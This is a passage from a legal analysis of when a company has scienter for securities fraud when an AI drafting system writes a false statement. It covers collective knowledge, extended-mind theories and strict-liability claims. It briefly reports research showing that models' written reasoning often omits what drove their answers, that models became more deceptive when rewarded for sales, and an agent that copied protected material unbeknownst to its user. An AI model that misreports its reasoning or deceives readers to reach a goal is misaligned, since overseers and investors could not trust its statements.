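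Posner was more generous to investors when he discussed a similar case in *Makor*. He read *Southland* as implying that if an employee knowingly supplied false information to help the company, the company would be liable although the deceived executives would not. The *Tellabs* investors had not made that argument, so he did not decide it. He was clear, however, about an employee who hides his own embezzlement and thereby inflates the company's reported assets. That employee's scienter is not attributed to the company, even if he knows that the company will mislead investors, because he is not acting on its behalf. A sales vice president who falsifies records to protect a bonus falls between these two cases, since the false records make both the company and the vice president look better.

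### Knowing the truth without knowing of the statement

Under *Southland* and *Tupperware*, courts consider how an employee was connected to a statement. *In re Celgene Corporation, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2024), a decision by a trial court in New Jersey, explains why that connection matters even when judging the employee's own state of mind. The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, is one of the undecided courts.

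Celgene's executives had said that a drug the company was developing might reach annual sales of $4 billion to $6 billion. In 2017 its staff discovered that the body turned the drug into a by-product that needed further study. The company kept telling investors that it was on track to apply for approval by the end of the year. It did apply, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) returned the application as incomplete, and the shares fell about 8.5%. The investors' case relied on ten statements and three employees, which gave them 30 possible ways to show Celgene's scienter.

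The judge asked first whether a particular person had scienter, and then whether to impute it to the company. His example for the first step was a finance chief who knows that profits are falling. If she tells investors that profits are soaring, she probably means to deceive them. But if the company says so in a press release she didn't know about, the contradiction is no evidence of her intent. The same is true if the claim appears in an annual report that colleagues prepared without her while she was on holiday. Usually, the missing proof is that the person who knew the facts also knew about the statement.

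In the summer of 2017 two of the executives learned about the by-product from an email that also assured them, in detail, that it would not delay the application. They were entitled to believe it, so they had no scienter for the earliest statements. By early 2018 the FDA had refused Celgene's request to submit some studies late, and the judge held that a jury could find that both executives had scienter for the last three statements and could impute it to Celgene. He found that the third employee had no scienter and asked for more evidence about one executive's state of mind in the autumn of 2017. One of the two executives was no longer a defendant, but investors can rely on the scienter of someone they are not suing.

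The account manager in version B is in the same position as the finance chief who did not know about the press release. Combining her knowledge with the finance chief's words would show a contradiction within Northvale, but neither of them intended to deceive anyone.

### What the Exxon jury heard

Securities class actions rarely reach a jury, but a Dallas jury decided *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil* on 14 May 2026, after nearly ten years of litigation.

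The investors challenged three parts of Exxon's annual report for 2015. Exxon had counted its Kearl oil sands project in Canada as proved reserves, published average prices and costs for the project, and reported no loss in the value of its Rocky Mountain gas assets. It later removed all of Kearl from its proved reserves and wrote off about $2 billion, mostly for the Rocky Mountain assets.

The judge told the jury to consider the officials who made, ordered or approved each statement or furnished information or language for it, as *Southland* requires. A company can have scienter "only when that state of mind is possessed by a single corporate official", and the jury could not find scienter based on the collective knowledge of officers and employees. The jury found for Exxon and three former executives, including Rex Tillerson, the former chief executive, on every claim.

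The verdict does not establish that the instruction was particularly important to the outcome, although Goodwin's law firm newsletter, *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026), describes it that way. The jury would have needed the instruction only if it thought the statements were false and that knowledge of the truth was spread among several people. Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* (2026) reported that the jurors found Exxon had not lied at all, in which case nobody's scienter would have mattered.

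*Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line* (Todd, 2026) reports other reasons for the verdict from Exxon's lawyers. They credited company witnesses, who had a combined 386 years of experience at Exxon, with persuading the jury that they had tried to follow the rules. They also relied on an instruction that investors cannot prove fraud by hindsight, and the lead lawyer said "hindsight" nearly 20 times in closing. The lawyers are not neutral about why they won, but their explanation fits the verdict at least as well as Goodwin's does. The instruction is still useful evidence of how a Texas court would direct a jury in Northvale's case.

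### Can a dramatic falsehood still prove that somebody knew?

The General Motors example depends on the assumptions that officials who know the business approve important announcements and that they would notice if one were wildly false. An AI drafting system can undermine both assumptions.

Posner judged the strength of an inference by how well the alternatives could be ruled out. A patient with abdominal pain after an operation can be nearly sure of the cause only once a doctor has excluded almost everything else. In *Makor*, the alternative to a lie was a series of innocent human errors, which he thought far less likely. An AI model that can invent a figure and express it perfectly adds another innocent alternative.

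This could change the result of a case, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, in every 100,000 earnings releases, ten contain a deliberate lie of a certain kind and one contains the same falsehood because of a human mistake that nobody noticed. A lie is then ten times as likely as a mistake, and the inference of scienter is strong. If drafting systems add 20 unnoticed falsehoods of that kind to the same number of releases, an innocent explanation becomes about twice as likely as a lie (21 to 10), and an investor with no other evidence would lose under *Tellabs*.

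These estimates depend on how easily an informed reader would notice the falsehood. Nobody at General Motors who read the sentence could miss the difference between a million vehicles and none. If an error that large got past reviewers in only one of every 100,000 AI-drafted releases, a lie would still be five times as likely as an innocent mistake. The inference of fraudulent intent therefore still holds in the General Motors example, as long as somebody informed read the announcement.

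If nobody who knew the true figure read the statement, the company's innocent explanation would be that an official published its annual sales figure knowing that nobody had checked it. That is probably reckless in most circuits outside the Ninth, so the investor may still have a strong case without the inference that somebody lied.

The inference weakens much more for falsehoods like Northvale's. The sentence about large customers is important, but a busy finance chief could easily not know about a notice that arrived nine days earlier. When a person wrote such sentences, an investor could argue that the writer must have asked somebody in sales, so one of them knew the answer. But a model may have copied the sentence from last quarter's release without anybody asking sales.

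Repeated false statements are also weaker evidence of intent when an AI system drafts them. Posner relied on a series of false statements because several independent mistakes in the same direction are very unlikely. A drafting system's mistakes are not independent, since one stale record can produce the same false sentence in a release, a script and a quarterly report. This argument would not have helped Notebaert, who gave some of the false answers himself when analysts questioned him. Executives' unscripted answers may become more valuable to investors as models write more of a company's other statements.

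The first assumption fails when a chatbot answers investors directly, because no official approves each answer. Even a dramatically false answer would not suggest that anyone at the company knew it was false.

### Northvale under each rule

The table applies each existing rule to the four versions, assuming that the investor could prove all the facts. No court has decided a case like any of the four. An asterisk marks a prediction on a point that the court's decisions leave open. For version C, the table assumes that the sales vice president knew the records would feed the earnings release. For version D, it assumes that the investor relations manager read and deliberately removed a warning that the sentence was unconfirmed. In every version, the finance chief was at most careless.

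| Rule | A: nobody involved knew | B: account manager knew | C: vice president falsified data | D: manager removed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (*Southland*, *Diodes*) | No scienter | No scienter | Probably scienter, as an official who furnished information* | Scienter, as an official who furnished language* |
| Seventh Circuit (*Makor*) | No scienter | No scienter | Probably scienter if the vice president meant to help Northvale* | Scienter* |
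| Second Circuit (*Dynex*, *Jackson*) | No scienter* | No scienter | Scienter if the vice president counts as involved in spreading the fraud* | Probably scienter* |
| Ninth Circuit (*Glazer* and later cases) | No scienter* | No scienter* | Probably scienter, as a high-level executive* | Scienter if he consciously misled investors* |
| Sixth Circuit (*Omnicare*) | No scienter | No scienter | Scienter, as someone who furnished information | Scienter, as someone who prepared the statement |
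| Eleventh Circuit (*Tupperware*) | No scienter | No scienter | Doubtful without a direct link to the release* | Scienter* |
| First, Third, Eighth and Tenth Circuits (undecided) | Probably no scienter* | Probably no scienter* | Open* | Probably scienter* |

The rules agree about version A. The Second and Ninth Circuits have asterisks there only because they have not ruled out an exception for a sufficiently dramatic statement, and a sentence about one customer is unlikely to be dramatic enough. The rules also agree about version D, because the manager is a single person who had scienter and handled the draft. It would not help him that a model wrote the words, since he passed them to the finance chief as fit to publish.

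The outcome of Version B could change in the Sixth Circuit if the person who knew were more senior. Suppose the head of sales read the customer's notice, then saw the release the day it came out and decided to keep quiet. The head of sales would probably count as a high managerial agent who tolerated a false statement, so Northvale could have scienter. In the Eleventh Circuit, on Grant's reasoning, the same silence would not count toward scienter.

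Version C divides the circuits most, and a drafting system complicates it in two ways. First, the link between the fraud and the statement may be easier to prove. In *Tupperware* the investors could not show how false sales figures travelled from Mexico into the company's accounts. At Northvale a log could show that the drafting system read the vice president's false entry and wrote the sentence from it seconds later, although investors would seldom see the log before the motion to dismiss. Second, the vice president never sent anything to the people preparing the release, but typed the false entry into a sales database, where the drafting system later collected it. Northvale would argue that the false entry ended up in a public statement by chance. The investors would answer that entering data in a system known to write earnings releases is how people now furnish information for them. Their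 argument is stronger if the vice president knew about the system, and that knowledge would also show an intent to mislead investors as well as Northvale.

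## Whether information held by an AI system counts as the company's knowledge

Northvale looks safest in version A, because nobody involved in the release had seen or heard of the customer's notice. But the notice was in a database that the drafting system had read. An investor could argue that what the humans knew doesn't matter, since Northvale's own system had the correct information and Northvale published the opposite.

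For that argument to succeed, a court would have to accept that Northvale knew what its databases contained, or at least what its model retrieved from them. It would then have to accept that this knowledge can amount to scienter when no human at the company was even reckless.

### Adding up what employees know

The nearest existing doctrine is collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. Courts developed it for people, not databases, but it is the main way a company can know something that no single person there knows.

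The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed two to four checks at once with a teller, each for less than $10,000 but together for more. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felony counts of wilfully failing to report.

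The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know" in the course of their jobs. Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. The bank argued that this let the jury convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeals court disagreed. Large companies divide information among many people, and the court thought a company should not escape liability just because nobody had combined that information.

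Wilfulness was a separate question, which the judge said the jury could find if either an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other staff thought he was a bookie and suspected that he was splitting the checks to avoid the reports.

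Corporate defense lawyers Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) argue in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the court seemingly relied on Murphy's intent, so the bank was liable through ordinary respondeat superior. Their argument is only partly convincing. The jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the failures, and the testimony about a deliberate choice concerned one occasion, whereas the bank's convictions covered 31. The appeals court also said the staff's failure to ask questions could itself be flagrant indifference.

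The case gives some support to finding wilfulness in how an organisation behaves. But many people in the indifferent organisation suspected that something was wrong, whereas in version A nobody at Northvale who worked on the release suspected anything.

### Why the D.C. Circuit refused to pool knowledge in a fraud case

The main authority on the other side is the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It promised to avoid other work that could bias its advice and to disclose any conflict it found. It then worked for contractors on the cleanup of a federal site in Tennessee, where some of the material was to be recycled and sold.

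The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for public money. The jury found that the company had submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements, and the trial judge entered judgment for about $6.5 million.

As in the bank's case, the appeal was partly about the jury instruction. The judge had told jurors to combine what SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information", and that they could find SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. The instruction allowed the jury to hold SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the promise and the outside work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Judge Tatel thought this would punish a failure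 of communication as if it were fraud.

The decision weakens the case of Northvale's investor because the False Claims Act is easier to satisfy than Rule 10b-5. It covers reckless disregard of the truth and requires no specific intent to defraud. If pooled knowledge isn't enough there, it is hard to see how it could be enough under Rule 10b-5. Tatel also cited an earlier case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, in which the same court was "dubious of the legal soundness" of the theory that a company intends to defraud when its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know. The investor makes nearly the same argument in version B.

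Tatel wrote in the SAIC case that if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff could use that fact to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The plaintiff would still have to prove one of them and could not simply combine what individual employees knew.

He distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because pooling employees' knowledge in that case did not remove the need for wrongful intent in specific employees, but this overlooks the jury instruction on organisational indifference. His better reason was that Congress had already dealt with companies that divide up information, by making deliberate ignorance and recklessness enough for liability. Rule 10b-5 has no such provision, but the appeals courts accept recklessness as scienter, so the same reasoning applies fairly well.

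### Pooled knowledge and pooled intent

Nyquist and colleagues use an example to distinguish pooled knowledge from pooled intent, which courts and commentators often confuse. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. Employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certification. If a court pools their knowledge, the company knew both that it had made the certification and that the conflict existed. Pooled intent goes further by attributing a culpable state of mind to the company although neither employee had one.

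Version B follows the same pattern, with the finance chief as A and the account manager as B. Northvale would have scienter in that version only under a theory of pooled intent, which courts have generally rejected.

The prosecution of Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) is often cited as an exception. In September 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five knowing and wilful violations of the Pipeline Safety Act and of obstructing the investigation. The Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that prosecutors had won without establishing the "guilty mind" of any particular employee. Solow, a former federal prosecutor, called it the first adjudicated case in decades to hold a company liable for a wilful offence on a theory of collective intent, in his essay *What Does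 A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*

These accounts probably confuse two stages of the case. Before trial, PG&E complained that a prosecutor had told the grand jury it could charge the company on the basis of "the actions of all of its employees". The judge refused to dismiss the indictment, under a standard that made dismissal very unlikely. He stressed that nobody had asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information, and held that it could consider whether employees had together known of a duty and disregarded it. But according to Nyquist and colleagues, the judge told the trial jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Solow, however, wrote that the company's legal duty could establish wilfulness. Nyquist and colleagues are more reliable here because they cite the final instruction by number, and if they are right, the verdict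 did not depend on pooled intent.

The earlier cases that the PG&E judge relied on, many of them about trucking and other transport companies, also differ from Northvale's because those companies had a specific duty to act, such as keeping tired drivers off the road, and employees knew that the duty was not being met. Rule 10b-5 instead forbids deception, which is much harder to commit than a failure to act when the relevant information is scattered across a company.

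The Justice Department has moved further away from using collective knowledge theories to prosecute companies. *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, a speech from June 2025, describes new foreign bribery guidelines that direct prosecutors to focus on the misconduct of individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories". In December, Galeotti extended the point to white-collar cases generally, saying that it may be improper to charge a company based on knowledge spread across many employees, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA, White Collar Enforcement* (2025).

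These policy statements do not change the law. Nyquist and colleagues note that a case can outlast an administration and that Galeotti accepted there may be exceptions. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary of the December conference, the deputy attorney general told companies not to treat the bribery guidelines as shields. The policy also does not bind private investors or the SEC, which is a separate agency. In practice, the policy makes a federal prosecution of Northvale unlikely in version A or B.

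### Records that nobody read

A database entry is further from being knowledge than a fact an employee knows. Collective knowledge begins with people who knew something, but the notice in version A might have arrived by email and gone into the system without anyone opening it.

The best authority on this point is a libel case, *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama city commissioner sued the newspaper over an advertisement about the police's treatment of civil rights demonstrators, parts of which were false. To win, he had to prove actual malice, meaning that the newspaper knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Alabama courts had relied partly on articles in the newspaper's own files that would have exposed the errors. The Supreme Court held that "the mere presence of the stories in the files" did not establish knowledge, because the state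 of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. The Court considered the failure to check the files negligent at most.

Solow quotes this passage against the idea that a company knows whatever its parts know. It applies even better to a database than to employees, because the articles were accurate, in the company's possession, and available to anyone who looked. The case does not settle the question for securities fraud, because the Court was protecting criticism of public officials and deliberately made the test demanding. But actual malice and scienter under Rule 10b-5 are similar standards, since both depend on knowledge or recklessness about a particular statement.

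The investor might reply that Northvale should have known, since a single search would have found the answer. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Ladish Malting Co* (1998), a prosecution over a dilapidated fire escape, the trial judge told the jury that the company knew of the hazard if it "should have known" of it. The appeals court ordered a new trial because someone who should have known of a danger but didn't is careless, and a wilful violation requires more than carelessness.

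Northvale can still have notice of a fact that nobody there knows. If the customer's contract allowed it to cancel by emailing a certain address, the contract was probably ending from the day the email arrived, whether or not anyone read it. The law treats companies this way so that the other party need not worry about who reads its messages. But having notice through an unread email does not by itself mean that Northvale was lying about the customer.

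### Agent, tool or record

The notice in the example was more than a stored record, because the drafting system read the database. In a typical set-up, software searches the company's records and copies passages that look relevant into the model's input, and the model then writes the sentence. A log may record each step.

The search may have missed the notice, the model may have received it and written the false sentence anyway, or the model may have reported the conflict in a warning, as in version D. Until the system alerts a person, retrieval only moves the notice from one part of Northvale's computers to another, although the investor's argument sounds stronger the further the notice got through the system. Once somebody reads a warning, the investor no longer needs to argue that the system knew anything.

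An investor could argue that Northvale knows what its model retrieves because the model is its agent. Companies are treated as knowing what their agents know about matters within their work, largely because agents have a duty to pass such facts on. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds agency law useful for describing the problems of AI systems that act with little supervision, such as how much discretion they have and how much their users can see. But a model does not fit the definition of agency he cites from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which describes a relationship of trate between two persons who both agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A model is not a legal person, cannot consent and owes nobody a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement*'s commentary, published in 2006, classes computer programs as instrumentalities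 of the people who use them.

Treating the model as Northvale's agent would do little to help the investor, even if a court accepted the argument. It would make version A resemble version B, where the account manager is undoubtedly Northvale's agent and the investor still loses under nearly every rule on corporate scienter.

If the model is a tool, Northvale is responsible for what it produces. McMahon took that approach when she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" in the humanities grants case. But a tool's user does not automatically know everything the tool registers. Suppose a factory's pressure gauge shows a dangerous reading all night, nobody looks at it, and there is an explosion. The company may be liable, and it may have been reckless if it had decided that nobody need watch the gauge, but it would be odd to say it knew the pressure was too high. When a case depends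 on the state of mind of a program's user, a court can look to the humans behind the program, as Singapore's highest court did with the programmer of a trading system.

The system's retrieved passages and log are records. They are good evidence of what a person could have found out and when, but under *Sullivan*, as with a newspaper's archive, holding them does not by itself show that anyone at the company knew their contents.

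The *Southland* test concerns the state of mind of company officials, including those who "furnish information or language" for a statement. The investor might also argue that the model belongs in that group, since a drafting system furnishes nearly all the language. A court that agreed would then have to find that the model itself intended to deceive investors, or was reckless about it.

### Theories that would extend the company's mind

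Some scholars think the law should expand what counts as a company's mind. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, makes the most developed argument for this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (*North Carolina Law Review*). The law defines corporate misconduct through employees' misconduct, so he worries that a company that replaces employees with software may gradually escape liability for serious harm. He argues that courts should sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers and intending the decisions their automated systems make.

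Diamantis takes his justification from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it contains. Diamantis applies the same idea to companies, which rely on records and algorithms for much of their memory and decision-making.

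Northvale's customer database meets some of these conditions. The company relies on it every day, and the drafting system queries it for each release. If the database is part of Northvale's memory, Northvale knew about the notice.

But that still falls short of fraud, because a person can forget a letter they read last week and sincerely contradict it today. Genuine forgetting would have cleared Meers, the director in *Sundstrand*, and a Northvale with an extended memory would likewise have held the fact but failed to recall it when it made the statement. The theory therefore lets the investor establish knowledge but not intent, unless the system's choice of words also counts as the company's intention.

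Diamantis argues that automated decisions can be a company's intentions. That is persuasive for a program that sets prices or rejects job applicants, because the decision is exactly what the company wanted the program to make. A false sentence in a release is usually something the company's instructions tried to prevent. In a later article, *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes a different approach, under which a company would answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Northvale would meet both conditions. For claims that need no guilty mind, this would make Northvale liable much as respondeat superior does, but a fraud claim would still require something equivalent to scienter in the algorithm.

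A 2025 paper on extended cognition proposes a way to measure corporate knowledge. It treats knowledge as a capability that depends on how easily a company's systems can produce the answer to a question and how reliable the answer has proved in testing. It combines the two into a score for each fact, and the company counts as knowing any fact that scores above a set threshold. The paper also offers an index of what a whole firm is able to know, and relates its measures to legal categories such as actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness.

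The following formula is a simplified illustration of how such a score could work, and is not the paper's own. Let *e* be the share of test questions that the system answers wrongly, *c* the time an answer takes, and *b* the most time that the company could reasonably spend on one. The score is

S = (1 − e) × (1 − c/b).

Suppose Northvale's system can check in two minutes whether any customer above 10% of revenue has given notice, and in tests it was wrong 4% of the time. If the company could reasonably spend 20 minutes on the question, the score is the system's accuracy (0.96) times the share of the time limit left unused (0.9), or about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, Northvale counts as having known about the notice. If only the reasonable limit changes, to five minutes, the score falls to 0.96 × 0.6, or about 0.58, and Northvale counts as not having known.

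Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold and the limit without guidance from any existing rule of law. The score also describes what would have happened if someone had asked, and nobody at Northvale did. A high score is more relevant to recklessness, because publishing without running a two-minute query looks worse if that query would almost certainly have exposed the error. Even then, the score doesn't show whether the finance chief knew that the query existed.

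*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) looks at how the system behaves instead of what information it holds. It starts from the problem that an AI system cannot be sued, while the people around it can say they did not control what it did. In the paper's example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other programs that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful, and the user did not know about the copying.

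They use observable features of the system as evidence, with its goal-directedness standing in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They then divide responsibility among the developer, the company and the user according to how each contributed. They insist that this approach does not make the AI a person, because it is meant to "see through" the system's autonomy to the human choices behind it.

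The framework would work fairly well in version D. The investor relations manager told the model to make the quarter sound solid, so a draft that leaned towards good news would reflect a goal he had set. But the prompt and the removed warning already prove that goal without the framework. In version A, Northvale asked for an accurate release. The system had the information that made the sentence false, and nobody had designed a check to catch it, so the analysis would point to whoever designed the process. It would mostly show that this person failed to take care, which is not enough for fraud. The paper's five case studies cover a car collision, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing, and none involves a claim that depends on an intent to deceive.

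### Objections to treating retrieval as knowledge

All of these theories need evidence about what happened inside the system, which is hard to interpret. A log can prove that the model received the notice, but not why it wrote the opposite. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plaintiff would naturally quote from it, but it can be misleading. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Later models may differ, but a court would need expert evidence before it treated written reasoning as a record of intent. Asking the model afterwards would not solve the problem, because its answer would only be another plausible text.

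Retrieving information also differs from being aware of it, and the difference matters for fraud. When a person reads that the largest customer has left and then writes that no large customer has left, the contradiction strongly suggests dishonesty, because people rarely fail to notice such a conflict. A model can receive both the notice of the customer's departure and last quarter's release, and repeat the release's outdated statement with no plan to mislead anyone, so the contradiction is good evidence only that the system works badly.

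Courts can decide Northvale's case without resolving whether a model can intend to deceive. Some people would argue that a model does, in every sense that matters, if it pursues a goal and misleads readers to reach it. Studies of models that become more deceptive when developers reward them for sales lend this view some support. But even if a model can have intentions, a court would still need a reason to impute them to a company whose people did not share them, and agency law provides that reason only for agents.

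The most practical objection is that if a company counted as knowing everything its drafting system could read, its lawyers would advise it to let the system read less. Northvale might cut off the system's access to the folder of customer notices, the complaints log and the internal audit reports. Its releases would then contain more false sentences, but its legal position would improve. Under the investor's theory, a company would face more liability for connecting its drafting system to more complete records, even though investors should prefer companies that do so.

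A court could treat the disconnection as evidence of wilful blindness, following Tatel's remark about structures that block knowledge. Solow makes the same point about criminal cases, where the government can prosecute a company if an employee deliberately arranged for nobody to learn the truth. For the same reason, Nyquist and colleagues warn companies not to appear to exploit separate compartments of information. But companies often have good reasons to restrict access. The loss of a customer worth 14% of revenue is inside information until Northvale announces it, and limiting which people and systems can read the notice reduces the risk of insider trading. Privacy law, legal privilege and computer security can justify similar limits. An investor would have to show that somebody restricted the system to keep the truth out of the company's statements, so the case would again depend on a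 person's intent.

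## Claims that do not require intent

In version A nobody at Northvale had scienter, so a claim under Rule 10b-5 almost certainly fails. Anyone who wants to hold the company responsible needs a claim that does not depend on intent. US law has quite a few, but for most of them, either the company must be selling shares or only the SEC can bring them.

The type of document that contained the false sentence therefore matters. In the original example it was an earnings release, and Northvale was not selling shares, so the investors who lost money had bought from other investors. Suppose instead that Northvale sold 2 million new shares at $50 that week, and that the drafting system put the same sentence in the offering document.

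### Buyers in a public offering

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material falsehood in "any part of the registration statement", as quoted by Skadden. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The buyer does not have to prove scienter or negligence, and usually does not have to prove reliance. Northvale could argue that the sentence was immaterial, that the buyer knew the truth, or that the price fell for some other reason, but it would not be a defense that the model introduced the error by accident.

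Damages are broadly the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares were worth at the time of the suit. With the shares at $41, someone who bought 1,000 in the offering would recover $9,000, and all the buyers together could recover up to $18 million.

Section 11 also covers the directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) and experts such as the auditor, though an expert is liable only for the part it certified. Unlike the company, these defendants have a due diligence defence. For text that no expert certified, they must prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In the classic case, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the judge held an outside director liable although he had joined the board only about a month before the offering and had relied on assurances from his colleagues.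 The underwriters were also liable because they had accepted management's answers without checking them against the company's records.

A director who accepts a model's draft on trust is in much the same position, as is Northvale's finance chief, who signed. The finance chief read the release for 20 minutes, which may be careless at most and so defeats a fraud claim. But it is hardly a reasonable investigation of a statement that nine look-ups could have tested, so the finance chief would probably lose this claim.

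Leaving the sentence out might not have protected Northvale. Robinhood, the online broker, went public in July 2021 with a registration statement that featured strong first-quarter results, although trading on its platform had since dropped. The trial judge dismissed the investors' claims because the change was not extreme enough, but in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the only question is whether the newer information was material, as Skadden explains. An offering document that praised Northvale's customer base and omitted the notice could fail that test.

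Claims that require intent and claims that don't can fare differently in the same lawsuit. In October 2025, the Second Circuit revived Section 11 claims against the engineering company Abengoa, along with fraud claims. But it would not let the investors try again to show that the chief executive had scienter, because the suspicious timing of resignations was not enough.

The main obstacle under Section 11 is tracing. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that buyers must show that their shares were issued under the faulty registration statement. People who bought directly in the offering can easily show this. But if 2 million new shares mix with 50 million old ones, a share bought on the exchange has about a 4% chance of being new. Even a very high probability may not be enough. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), the Fifth Circuit rejected claims by shareholders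 who could show a more than 99% chance that their shares were new.

An earnings release normally falls outside Section 11. Companies "furnish" it to the SEC on Form 8-K, and a furnished document does not become part of a registration statement unless the company says so. However, many large companies keep a standing registration statement for selling shares at short notice, which automatically incorporates their quarterly reports. If Northvale's drafting system reuses the sentence in the next quarterly report and the company then sells shares, the sentence is part of the registration statement, even though no one wrote it for an offering.

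Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act covers false statements in a prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers, and in oral communications connected with a public offering. Buyers can sue whoever sold them the shares or solicited the sale for gain. They can return the shares for the price plus interest, less any income received, or claim damages if they have already sold. The seller is not liable if it proves that it did not know of the error and could not have known with reasonable care. Northvale would struggle to prove this, because the notice had been in its database for nine days.

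Courts are strict about who counts as a seller. In a 2025 case against the solar equipment maker Shoals, a Tennessee judge let the Section 11 claims proceed against every defendant but dismissed the Section 12(a)(2) claims, because some defendants were not sellers in the required sense and the investors had not linked their purchases to any particular seller.

### Negligence under Section 17(a)

The SEC has a broader tool in Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Peter Aaron supervised salesmen at a New York brokerage. Two of them told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, was about to sell a new small car. Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer told Aaron more than once that this was untrue, and Aaron did little to stop it.

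The Court interpreted each of the three parts of Section 17(a) according to its own wording. Part (1) forbids schemes "to defraud", which implies scienter. Part (2) forbids obtaining money or property by means of an untrue statement, and the Court found it "devoid of any suggestion whatsoever of a scienter requirement". Part (3) forbids practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer, so it depends on their effect. Negligence is enough for parts (2) and (3). The Court also held that the SEC, like private investors, must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5.

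Most appeals courts have held that investors cannot sue under Section 17(a). The section also applies only to the offer or sale of securities. The SEC would have a good case over the offering, because Northvale raised $100 million with the help of a false sentence that nobody had properly checked. A case over the earnings release would be harder, because the SEC would have to connect the release to a sale, such as shares issued to staff under an employee stock plan, and argue that the release helped Northvale raise money from that sale.

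The SEC can seek an injunction, the return of profits and a civil penalty. The lowest penalty tier does not require fraud. For a company it was about $118,000 per violation in 2025, or the company's gain from the violation if that was larger.

### Reports, records and disclosure controls

Section 13(a) of the Exchange Act requires listed companies to file accurate annual, quarterly and current reports. Appeals courts have held since the 1970s that the SEC need not prove scienter for a violation, and companies have no reasonable-care defence. Because Northvale furnished its release on an 8-K, which is a current report, Section 13(a) can apply to the false sentence even though Section 11 does not. A Section 13(a) claim is probably the simplest one against the company in version A.

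Investors cannot sue under Section 13(a), but Section 18 of the same Act lets them sue over a false statement in a document filed with the SEC. Section 18 does not cover a release that is furnished rather than filed, and a defendant is not liable if it proves it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false.

The Exchange Act also requires companies to keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. In version A the customer's notice was recorded correctly, so this duty adds little. In version C it matters more, because an SEC rule forbids anyone from falsifying a company's accounting records and does not require intent. The SEC would have to show that the customer data the vice president falsified were part of those records.

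A disclosure controls claim fits version A best. Rule 13a-15 requires a company to have procedures designed to ensure that information it must report is "accumulated and communicated to the issuer's management" in time to decide on disclosure. Northvale's next quarterly report very likely had to discuss the loss of a customer worth 14% of revenue. The notice reached a database and a model, but no procedure brought it to a person.

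The SEC has applied this rule to First American, a title insurer. In 2019 a journalist told the company that its website was exposing customers' documents, and the company issued a public statement and an 8-K. The executives responsible for these disclosures did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and left it unfixed. First American settled for $487,616 in 2021, and the SEC did not allege that anybody had lied. The facts closely resemble version B.

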